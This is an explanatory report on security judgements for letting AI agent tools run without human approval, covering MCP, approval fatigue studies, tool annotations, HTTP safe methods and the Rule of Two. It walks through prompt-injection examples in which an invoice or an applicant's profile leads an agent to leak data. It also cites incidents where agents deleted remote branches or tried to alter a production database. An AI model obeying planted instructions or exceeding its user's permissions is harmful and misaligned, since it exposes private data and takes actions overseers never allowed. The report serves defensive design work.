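# Security certification of AI tools for running without human approval

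## Tools, approval prompts and unattended execution

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. A language model by itself only produces text. It can list the steps of an errand, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. An agent can do these steps by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model with a name, a description and defined arguments, such as a file search that takes a folder and a range of dates. A call is one use of a tool with particular argument values.

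Some tool calls only look something up, but others delete a file, pay a supplier or publish a message, so many agent products pause before a call until a person allows or refuses it. The request shown to that person is an approval prompt. Unattended execution means running a call without a person approving that call. Anyone who lets a tool run this way makes a security judgement about it, whether or not they write it down. A certification is such a judgement made by a party other than the tool's author, after reviewing the tool against stated requirements.

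### The path of one request

A model uses external tools through two programs, the host and the server. The host is the application that runs the model, forwards its tool calls and can ask the user first. The server offers tools to the host and is often written by a third party. Many hosts and servers exchange tool descriptions and calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that a small component inside the host, called the client, handles the connection to each server, though in practice people often say "client" to mean the whole application.

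Suppose that in early October a user types "find last month's invoices and email a summary to my accountant", and the host is connected to a file server and an email server.

1. The host has already requested a list of tools from each server, and each has returned names, descriptions and argument formats. The host passes these to the model along with the user's sentence.
2. The model produces a proposed call: the file search, with the folder "Invoices" and the dates 1 to 30 September. So far this is only text, and nothing has run.
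3. The host reads the proposal. Here it can ask the user, showing the tool and its arguments and waiting for an answer. It can also consult its allowlist, the list of tools or call patterns that it runs without asking.
4. The host sends the call to the file server, which searches the disk and returns eleven file names.
5. The host adds the file names to the text that the model works from. The model proposes to read the first file, then the second, and so on. Each of the eleven reads passes through the host, and at each the host can ask.
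6. The model proposes to send an email, with a recipient, a subject line and a body. The host can ask once more. This is the last point at which a refusal does any good, because the user cannot call the message back once the email server has sent it.
7. The model writes a closing line to tell the user that the email has gone.

A host can show as many as thirteen approval prompts for this task or none at all, and the protocol permits both. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving the user. Only 37.2% of the 1,723 open-source hosts that Majeed and colleagues examined hold a call until somebody approves it.

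Step 5 carries a separate risk because the model receives the invoices' text in the same stream as the user's request, and a stranger may have written some of that text. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an invoice could contain an instruction to send the whole folder to another address. The file server would have worked as intended, and the damage would occur at step 6, through a different tool.

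An agent can also make harmful tool calls without an attacker's involvement. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its agent for writing and running software, gives examples from an internal incident log, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction and trying to alter a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to a model that understood the goal but went further than the user would have allowed.

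### Why people stop asking

Thirteen approval prompts is a lot for a job that takes a person a few minutes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive, then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another saw no way to go through all the requests. Some agents also run for hours, or as background jobs with no screen attached, when no one is there to approve their requests.

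The second reason is that prompts lose their value with repetition. Psychologists call the fading response to a repeated signal habituation. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence against approval prompts than it seems, though it is often cited as such, because most requests may well deserve approval. If 20 of 1,000 prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves the other 980, or 98%. A worse reviewer, who refuses 70 at random, has a lower approval rate of 93% but stops only one or two of the 20 bad calls on average. Anthropic doesn't break down the 93% by kind of request, and some refusals may come from users who changed their minds rather than saw a danger. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude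 Code*, gives a rate of 97% and says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The difference between the two figures could come from a change in what the product asks about as easily as from a change in how carefully people answer.

### What reviewers catch

Measuring how well people review requests requires knowing in advance which ones should be refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond anything the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching requests, or 40.3%.

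Participants distinguished between actions, approving a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time and a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time. Many travellers would welcome that call, so counting it as a failure is harsh. Without it, the approval rate for actions nobody had requested falls to about 32%. Fatigue explains little of this, since the whole session lasted about eleven minutes. Reducing the number of prompts did not help either. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and left ten for the participants, who approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. The money and messages were imaginary, which may have made participants more relaxed than they would be at home.

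Over longer periods habituation does seem to set in, though the best evidence comes from code review rather than approval prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The size of the changes under review stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Some of the rise could still reflect earned trust, because size is a crude measure of how much scrutiny a change needs. Code review is also less hurried than answering a prompt that holds up a running task.

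Of the 107 respondents whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7% said that they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share of developers who do so was highest for access to the internet, external services and connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

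Among developers who closely review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The share was higher among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more loosely, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect file changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look, perhaps because they have something concrete to check.

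Effort alone may not be enough to find silent defects in an agent's work. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never generated the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a good deal.

Asking for approval more often can reduce safety if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires. This result comes from a model rather than from observing reviewers, so it depends on how quickly people tire. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with eighteen, but a difference of eight prompts in one short session is a weak test of the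 idea.

On this evidence, an approval prompt stops some bad tool calls but lets a substantial share through. None of these studies measures that share for experienced users facing real requests at work, which is the number most useful for deciding whether to remove the prompt.

### What can take the place of the prompt

An organisation that wants fewer prompts can review tools in advance and allowlist those that pass. Claude Code comes with a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reads and text searches.

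The agent can also run in a sandbox, which limits the damage from a bad tool call by restricting the files, networks and credentials a running tool can reach. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

An automated approver, usually a second model, can allow or block each tool call in place of a person. Anthropic made one the default on several of its plans and reports that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it conceded in an earlier post that switching to an automated approver is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves each action carefully.

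The last option is no check at all, which takes no effort to maintain and offers no protection.

A host could combine these, but the products on sale offer a narrower choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control. A reviewed allowlist is attractive by comparison. If the user in the invoice example lets the file search and file reader run unattended and keeps the prompt for email, thirteen prompts become one, which appears before the step the user cannot undo. How well this works depends on whether the two file tools were correctly judged safe.

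### From tools that read to tools that act

A mistaken judgement does more harm when the tool can change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and sorted them by their direct effect. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the model by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% of total usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

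"Usage" here means downloads. Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to download counts from two public package registries. A download records that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. The counts leave out the ready-made connections inside chat products, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The series also starts in the month of the protocol's release, when there was little to download. Counting published tools instead of downloads gives a different split, with about half only reading and 36% acting. The growth is therefore in what developers choose to install, and its direction is clear enough even if the exact percentages are uncertain.

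General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, account for much of the rise. They are hard to assess in advance because a tool that clicks a mouse can take any action the screen allows. A reviewer can think through how a single-purpose tool might go wrong, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency through one service.

An approval prompt shows a person the call they are deciding on, but a person who lets a tool run unattended decides once about calls nobody has seen yet. What is that person claiming about the tool, and what must a security review establish to justify the claim? How long does the claim hold, given that the author can change the tool and others can change the systems around it? What should happen when a tool that passed the review turns out to be unsafe?

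## What it means to call a tool safe to run unattended

A person who lets a tool run unattended is claiming that, with given credentials and in a given environment, every call with permitted arguments will have only effects the user would accept without being asked. People usually shorten this to "the tool is safe", which leaves out the arguments, the credentials, the environment and what the user would accept, although a change in any of these could make the claim false.

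In the invoice example, the permitted arguments for the file search might be the folder "Invoices", its subfolders and any range of dates. The credentials are the user's own account on the laptop, and the environment is that laptop with its present disk and network connection. Each call gives the model a list of file names, and the user is content for this to happen forty times a day without being notified.

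"Every call" includes calls that a model makes because it misread a request or followed an instruction that a stranger planted in an invoice. The claim still has to hold for these calls, because it concerns what the tool can do with the permitted arguments. This makes the claim demanding but useful, since nobody has to predict how the model will behave if the claim is true.

Accepting an effect without being asked is a stricter standard than approving it when asked. Most of Yan's participants approved the phone call to the airport when a prompt showed it to them, but fewer might have been happy to learn of it afterwards. Someone can approve a $40 booking fee and still object to finding it on a bank statement. The standard also depends on what the user finds acceptable, so harm to other people counts only as far as the user, or the user's employer, cares about it.

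### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Suppose an analyst at an online shop lets a tool run unattended for database queries that read the orders table. The tool connects through a read-only account that shows only her region's data, and it queries a copy of the database that the shop refreshes each night. Assume that the tool is safe to run unattended under these conditions.

If she drops the limit on arguments, the model can send any query, including one that reads the table of customers' home addresses. It can also send a command to delete the orders, though the read-only account would block it. Having several conditions is useful because one can partly make up for the loss of another.

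If a colleague reconnects the tool through an administrator's account, the query that used to return one region's orders will return the whole company's, even though the tool's code, its description and the query the model sends have not changed.

A tool's safety also depends on its environment, even when the arguments and credentials stay the same. A slow query that inconveniences nobody on the nightly copy can delay customers who are trying to pay if it runs on the live database.

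Without the word "every", the claim means only that calls are usually harmless. If one call in a thousand does damage and the agent makes 200 calls a day, the analyst should expect damage about every five days.

A tool's effects can be judged only against what the user accepts. The analyst may accept the model seeing order values, while a colleague at another firm has a contract that forbids sending customer data to outside companies, including the one that runs the model. They could make the same call with the same tool and rightly disagree about whether it is safe to run unattended.

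A safety claim that holds for one set of arguments also holds for any subset of it, but gives no information about arguments outside the set. For example, a user who approved searches of the "Invoices" folder has not approved searches of the whole disk.

### Properties that people mistake for safety

Several familiar properties of a tool sound similar to being safe to run unattended. Each is worth knowing, but a tool can have any of them and still do something its user would have refused.

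| Property | What it means | A tool that has it and fails the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No call changes stored data | A file reader that can open a list of passwords |
| Non-destructive | Calls add things and never overwrite or delete | A tool that sends email to any address |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | A tool that deletes a file by name |
| Reversible | Someone can restore the earlier state | A tool that makes a private document public |
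| Free of known vulnerabilities | Nobody has reported a security flaw in the code | A payment tool that pays whomever the model names |
| Written by a trusted author | The author is careful and means no harm | A reputable company's tool for running any shell command |

A reversible action can still do lasting harm, because undoing a change to a system doesn't undo what people or other programs did in response to it. If a tool makes a private document public, the owner can restore the original setting an hour later, but strangers keep whatever they copied in the meantime.

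The last two rows concern the quality of the code and the intentions behind it. They matter a good deal because a flaw or a dishonest author can make a tool do things outside its description. However, the payment tool has no flaw and does what its author intended. The harm comes from the model's choice of payee. Conversely, a tool with a known vulnerability can still meet the claim if an intruder could reach nothing from inside its sandbox.

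### MCP's four hints

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach labels, called tool annotations, to a tool. Four of them describe the tool's behaviour as true-or-false values. These are called hints because a server can set them wrongly. The definitions below follow *Class ToolAnnotations*, the protocol's documentation for one of its programming libraries.

| Hint | Default | What "true" means | Part of the safety claim it addresses |
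|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | false | The tool reads without changing state | Effects: whether there are any changes |
| destructiveHint | true | The tool may overwrite or delete, as well as add | Effects: what kind of change |
| idempotentHint | false | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Effects: whether repeats add up |
| openWorldHint | true | The tool can deal with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | Environment: how far the tool reaches |

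If a server supplies no labels, the worst-case defaults apply. A host should assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, that repeated calls have additional effects, and that the tool interacts with outside entities. The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that aren't read-only.

On the protocol's blog, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest how a host could use each hint. The host could skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool from a trusted server, show a warning for a destructive tool, and safely retry an idempotent call after a failure. It could also check an open-world tool's output more closely, because that output may contain text from strangers. Depending on the deployment, an open-world tool could be one that reaches beyond the local machine or one that reaches beyond the company's network.

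Three of the hints describe effects and one describes part of the environment. None of them mentions credentials, limits the tool's arguments, or indicates whether the user would object. For example, a tool that sends email adds a message and deletes nothing, so its developer can correctly set destructiveHint to false. That hint is meant to trigger a warning, but the user won't get one from it here, even though nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

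There is also no hint for confidentiality. The blog lists five open proposals for further annotations, including a secretHint and an unsafeOutputHint. GitHub and OpenAI wrote another, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in production. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July revision lists no change to the annotations, although the revision removes sessions and changes much of how hosts and servers connect.

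### "It only reads, so it is safe unattended"

Skipping the approval dialog for read-only tools is reasonable if being read-only is enough to make a tool safe. The argument that it is enough needs at least three premises, which people seldom spell out.

1. No call to the tool changes anything.
2. A call that changes nothing has one effect, which is that the model receives the result.
3. The user accepts the model receiving any result that the tool can return.

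If all three premises are true, the user accepts every effect the tool has, and it can run unattended. Some tools satisfy all three, such as a search over a folder of published manuals on the user's own disk. But other tools that people would describe as read-only fail at least one.

**A web fetch whose address carries private data.** The tool takes a web address and returns the page. An address can also contain information, such as the search terms that usually appear in the address bar after a search. If the agent includes a client's name or an account number in the address, the site's owner receives it with the request. The user's files don't change, but the second premise fails because the request is itself a message to someone else. Fielding (2022) warns in *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for requests between browsers and websites, that forms which build an address from what a user types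 can put sensitive data where it doesn't belong. The open-world hint marks the tool as one that reaches outside, but the suggested response is mostly about checking what comes back. A limit on arguments does more, because the user could permit only a fixed list of addresses, which would leave the agent nowhere to put the account number.

With a file reader that can reach passwords, the first two premises can hold while the third fails. Once the tool returns a password, the password is part of the text that the model works from. In many products that text goes to the model provider's computers, and it remains available for later calls through other tools. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed were more careful about this than about any other kind of action, so in practice many of them already reject the third premise.

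A tool can be labelled accurately and still be unsafe to run without approval. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) labelled all 18 tools on the protocol's own example server to give developers a complete reference. One of them, get-env, returns all the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and access keys. It is accurately labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and closed-world, the most reassuring value for each of the four hints. The tool is meant for debugging, where the developer wants to see this output, but a host that skipped prompts because of these labels would pass any passwords or keys to the model without asking the user.

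Suppose an agent uses a paid search tool that costs two cents per search. If the agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and makes 5,000 searches, it spends $100. Whether the first premise fails depends on what counts as a change. The developer may well label the tool read-only because searching doesn't change the index. But under the library documentation's stricter definition, read-only tools create, update or delete no data "in any system", and a charge updates somebody's billing records.

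This case also shows that the safety claim has to cover the combined effects of a tool's calls. The user would accept any single two-cent search and objects only to the total. No limit on the wording of a search can control total spending, but changing the tool's credentials to those of a prepaid account with $5 in it can.

A test runner starts a project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the project works, and reports which ones passed. The tests are code from the project, and running them lets that code do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and contacting other computers. Running tests can therefore do more than inspect the project, even though it feels like an inspection.

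Restricting a test runner's arguments does little to make it safe, since it may take none. Its effects depend on the files in the project, some of which the agent may have just written and others of which may come from outside contributors. Whether it is safe to run unattended therefore has to depend on the environment. In a sandbox with a disposable copy of the project, no network access and no credentials, a user can accept nearly anything the tests might do. The same test runner doesn't qualify as safe to run unattended on an ordinary laptop where it can reach the user's keys.

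### A write that version control can undo

Although some tools that only read are unsafe to run unattended, some that write may be safe. Suppose an agent edits a file in a project under version control, which is software that stores successive versions of the files so that a programmer can compare them and go back. The edit overwrites the previous text, so the agent's tool is neither read-only nor non-destructive, and a host that follows the hints would ask before every edit.

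Many programmers would let a tool make those edits without asking them first, which can be reasonable under three conditions. The previous version must be saved in version control before the edit, because version control cannot restore work that nobody saved to it. The tool must be able to write to the project's files but unable to alter the stored history. Nothing may act on the new text before a person has looked at it, which rules out a project that publishes its website automatically whenever a file changes. Under these conditions, the worst result of a bad edit is some wasted time.

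Even when every earlier version is saved, undoing a tool's edits can take more time than the user would accept. Reversing one edit takes seconds, but finding and reversing 300 edits a week later, after the programmer has built further work on them, could take days. The argument that a tool is safe because its edits can be undone works best when someone reviews the changes soon and in manageable amounts.

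So being read-only is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be safe to run unattended. The label is still useful, because a reviewer who knows that a tool changes nothing can rule out deleted files and altered records, and can focus on what the tool discloses, what it costs and what it returns.

### Safe methods on the web

Long before AI agents, browsers and search engines were sending web requests that nobody had approved one by one. HTTP, the protocol that Fielding's standard defines, addresses this by labelling kinds of request. Every request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit something for processing or DELETE to remove something. The standard calls a method safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm,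 loss of property or unusual burden on the server. GET is safe, as are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, which ask for information about a page or a connection.

The label exists to permit automatic retrieval. Search engines use programs called spiders, which follow links from page to page, and some browsers load pages before the user asks for them (prefetching). The label identifies the requests that these programs can send automatically without risking damage. It also lets a browser restrict the automatic use of unsafe methods when handling untrusted content.

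HTTP treats idempotence as a separate property from safety. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, a browser can repeat an idempotent request whether or not the first one got through. DELETE is idempotent, since deleting a page twice has the same intended effect as deleting it once, but it isn't safe. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft for a new kind of request, declares its method both safe and idempotent so that caching and automatic retries can work. MCP's read-only and idempotent hints make much the same distinction.

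Fielding's definition is weaker than the claim that a tool is safe to run unattended in one respect: it covers what the client asks for, but not what the server then does. A server may respond to a safe request with side effects, even harmful ones, but under the standard the client didn't request them and cannot be held accountable. The standard's examples are a log file that grows with each request until the disk is full, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. This is a sensible way to assign blame when the client and server belong to different parties, but it is less helpful to a user who has lost a file.

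At the other extreme, MCP's library documentation allows a read-only tool no side effects except using computing resources. Taken literally, this excludes almost any tool that contacts another computer, because the other computer usually records the request. Developers who label a web fetch as read-only are presumably applying something closer to HTTP's definition.

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Google Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing, partly by prefetching the pages behind links. Within two days, the Chicago software company 37signals reported in a weblog post, *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005), that users' pages were vanishing from Backpack, its new service for organising personal information. The company traced the losses to the accelerator, which was following links such as "delete this" despite dialogs that asked users to confirm a deletion.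 On the same day as the 37signals post, Willison (2005) made the same observation about password-protected applications in general in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*.

Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few users had lost accounts on Backpack and Basecamp, both 37signals products. He also reported that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of identifying the cause. A programmer in Britain told Hicks that he could no longer use his web email, apparently because the accelerator kept following the link that signed him out.

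The evidence for the deletions is the company's own hurried diagnosis. Marissa Mayer of Google at first told Hicks that most such reports appeared unsubstantiated. One developer who commented on the 37signals post tested pages with delete links and lost nothing, and another suspected a different fault in the accelerator. Still, both sides conceded points that support the company's account. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, admitted that a deletion should technically sit behind a button, which is how web pages normally send requests other than GET, and not behind a link. Mayer said that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, on the assumption that only those performed actions, and that this assumption might be wrong.

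People disagreed about who was at fault. Under an early version of HTTP, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, GET should never mean anything other than retrieval. The version in force in 2005 used the phrase "SHOULD NOT", which in technical standards allows exceptions for good reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued in the comments that many developers had such a reason, because their delete links were behind a login that kept spiders out. Bicking sided with the developers and complained that purists attend to HTTP at the expense of "The Web That We Have". Others replied that prefetching posed no danger to anyone who followed the standard.

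Hansson's point about the login explains the change. Spiders visit a site without logging in, so they never encountered the delete links. The accelerator worked alongside the user's browser and had access to whatever the user could see after signing in. Automatic link-following, previously harmless to these applications, became destructive when done with a user's credentials, although neither the applications nor the standard had changed. A reviewer could have watched spiders crawl Backpack for a year without learning of this risk.

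Under the current standard, if an address selects an action, as "page?do=delete" does, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods. Even full compliance would leave some problems, as two other commenters pointed out in 2005. One had built systems that lock a record when somebody opens it for editing, so a program that opened every record in advance would lock out everyone else. The other asked how many sites could cope if prefetching multiplied their traffic by twenty overnight. In both cases, requests that are harmless when a person makes them occasionally cause problems when a program makes them constantly.

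### GitLab's read, write and delete classes

GitLab, a platform where teams store and manage software projects, sorts its AI agents' tools into three classes. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a feature still in beta, Read tools only retrieve or display information, Write tools create or modify resources, and Delete tools delete or irreversibly remove them. Administrators can let each tool run without approval, require the user's approval first, or make the tool unavailable to the agent. By default, only Write and Delete tools require approval.

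Letting Read tools run without a prompt by default assumes that reading is safe. This is sensible for a tool that displays a task description the user could open anyway. But by the definitions alone, the web fetch, the file reader and the paid search would also be Read tools and run without a prompt. The edit that version control can undo would be a Write tool and need approval every time. The test runner doesn't fit any class well, because what it creates or deletes depends on the project's code.

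GitLab's rules cover more of the safety claim than the three classes suggest. They can vary with the user's role, which often corresponds to the user's permissions and therefore to the credentials. They can also vary by project, which covers part of the environment. A project may tighten its parent group's rule for a tool but may not relax it, so a team with sensitive code can require a prompt where other teams have none.

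The treatment of missing information is less consistent. If the system that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools, which is the cautious choice. But according to the documentation, a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking for approval, which seems to conflict with the defaults that require approval for Write and Delete tools. If this applies to unclassified tools, it is the opposite of MCP's approach, in which the host should assume the worst when a label is missing.

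These settings leave out one part of the claim, the arguments passed to the tool. Each tool has one mode for all its calls, so an administrator can't let a file reader run without approval in the documentation folder while requiring approval everywhere else.

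## Whether the judgement applies to a tool, a call or a session

GitLab has one rule per tool, but an allowlist entry can be narrower and cover only calls whose arguments match a pattern. A host can also judge the whole set of tools an agent has in a session, a continuous run in which the model keeps working from the same accumulated text. A reviewer can instead judge the host's decision procedure, meaning the rules or the model that allow or block each call as it arises.

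| What someone classifies | What the judgement captures | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Everything the tool can do with any arguments | The difference between its harmless and harmful calls | Anyone who can read the code and knows the credentials |
| A call pattern (a tool plus limits on its arguments) | The effects of a narrow group of calls | Effects that depend on files outside the call, or on other tools | The user or administrator who writes the rule |
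| The tools in a session | Harm that takes several tools | Harm that takes only one | Whoever connects the tools, since no tool's author knows what else is present |
| The host's decision procedure | Calls that nobody foresaw | Single errors behind a good average | Mostly the host's maker |

For most tools that take actions, the call pattern is the best thing to approve in advance, because a person can think it through. Approving patterns also requires a rule for the whole session, since calls that are harmless separately can do damage together. Calls that fit no pattern still need a decision from a person or from the host's procedure.

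### Tools that are too broad to classify

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent's shell tool usually takes one main argument, the text of the command. Through it the model can list a folder, erase it or upload it. Like the test runner, an unrestricted shell can therefore qualify as safe in a disposable sandbox with no credentials and no network, but not on a laptop used for work. If the shell is classified as a single tool, the user must either approve every folder listing or let deletions run without approval.

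The shell's credentials don't show whether a particular command is authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

A rule for a call pattern is easier to judge. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* discusses standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later calls that match it run without a prompt. It advises limiting each approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. For example, an approval might permit only the project's code formatter, refunds under $20 on existing orders, or reads from one folder.

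A standing grant moves human judgement from the moment of the call to the moment of the grant, and the rest of AWS's advice follows from that. Grants should be revocable and auditable, so that someone who finds a bad refund can trace which grant allowed it and who made that grant. Riskier operations should either get no standing approval or need confirming again at set intervals. AWS says nobody should issue a wildcard grant, which approves all future operations of a type whatever their parameters, because it removes people from every decision about that type. AWS gives no measurements to support this advice, and narrow grants mean writing more rules and answering more prompts for operations the rules don't cover.

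Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had set up blanket rules for convenience while they were still approving other actions by hand. When a user switches to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, Claude Code drops rules known to allow arbitrary code to run. These include unrestricted shell access, wildcard rules for script interpreters such as Python, and package managers' commands for running scripts. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows any program. If those rules stayed active, the second model would never review the commands most able to do damage. Narrow rules, such as one for running code formatters, carry over.

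Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. The list would have to include every program that can run other programs, and developers keep writing new ones. The fixed allowlist of built-in tools doesn't have this problem, because Anthropic wrote those tools and can examine each one. Administrators are therefore safer listing the narrow patterns they allow than trying to list every broad pattern to block.

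Claude Code uses several units of judgement at once. It allows some tools outright and allows file edits inside the project folder, where the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web fetches and outside tools that match no remaining rule go to the second model.

### Tools that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a recruiter gives an agent three tools, each of which has passed its own review. The first searches her mailbox and sends the results only to the model, which her firm permits. The second reads pages on a fixed list of job boards, so the agent can't put private information into a web address of its own choosing. The third can message any applicant on those boards. Its reviewer assumed that the model would know only the job advert and whatever the recruiter typed, in which case the worst outcome would be a clumsy message.

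Now an applicant adds a line to his public profile asking any AI agent that reads it to send him the salary offers made to other candidates. The agent reads the profile, searches the mailbox and sends him the figures. Every call stays within its approved arguments. The reviewer's assumption about the messaging tool was true until somebody connected the mailbox, so each tool's classification depends in part on the other tools in the session.

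*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, because a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions inside the content it reads. Willison attributes the risk to how easily users can mix tools from different sources. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't protect a user who combines tools that together provide all three capabilities.

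Removing the job-board reader wouldn't be enough to fix the recruiter's problem, because anyone can email her and the mailbox search will return the message.

| Tool | Returns private data | Returns text from strangers | Sends information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Job-board reader, fixed sites | No | Yes | No |
| Messages to applicants | No | No | Yes |

The mailbox search and the messaging tool are enough by themselves, and a single server can be enough too. Willison cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports written by strangers, read private projects and publish proposed changes.

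There are too many combinations of tools to certify each one. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a twenty-first adds another 20 pairs and 190 triples. Users also choose their own combinations, which can include tools from developers who don't know of each other.

Labelling each tool avoids the need to list every risky combination of tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed three labels per tool, for whether it reads private data, whether it sees untrusted content and whether it can send data out. Twenty tools then need 60 yes-or-no answers, and each new tool needs three more. The session needs only one rule, that all three properties never come together without a person's explicit approval. This rule works for combinations of any size because the host only has to check which labels are present, whichever tools they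 came from.

A host can apply the rule to all connected tools or only to those the agent has used so far. Applying it to all connected tools is simpler but would put the recruiter's agent under supervision all day. If the rule covers only the tools used so far, the agent can message applicants freely until it searches the mailbox. That search brings in both private data and text from strangers, so the host then requires approval for each message. The recruiter can restore unattended messaging by starting a new session, if no saved notes carry the mailbox contents into it.

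The maintainers say that a tool such as an email search is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on the session. The four existing hints don't supply the missing labels, but several open proposals would. A working group is considering whether to label a tool's results too, and whether a host should evaluate some labels while the agent runs. Labelling results would help with the recruiter's mailbox, where a search that returns only sent mail is less worrying than one that returns mail from strangers.

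### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties without starting a new session should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Properties B and C are both broader than in Willison's version. For example, a tool that only deletes files has property C, even though it sends nothing out.

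Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that manages a person's email. The designers can remove A by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To limit C, they can let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Most people would want to limit C, since an email assistant that ignores strangers or has no access to the inbox isn't much use. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. It could browse the open web first and then gain access to internal systems once the host has switched off its outside communication, as long as that communication can't be switched back on.

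Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that the original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. He argued that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts to a company's public account might have no secrets to leak, but a stranger's comment could still determine what the company publishes. Someone could defend the rule by counting the account as a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But if B covers everything whose misuse would matter, few useful agents lack it, and the rule comes close to requiring supervision whenever an agent reads strangers' text and acts.

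Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst consequences of prompt injection, not as proof that an agent with only two of the properties is safe. It lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't cover. A session rule wouldn't have stopped the agent that deleted remote branches after misreading a request, because nobody had planted malicious instructions. Preventing that deletion would have required a limit on the call.

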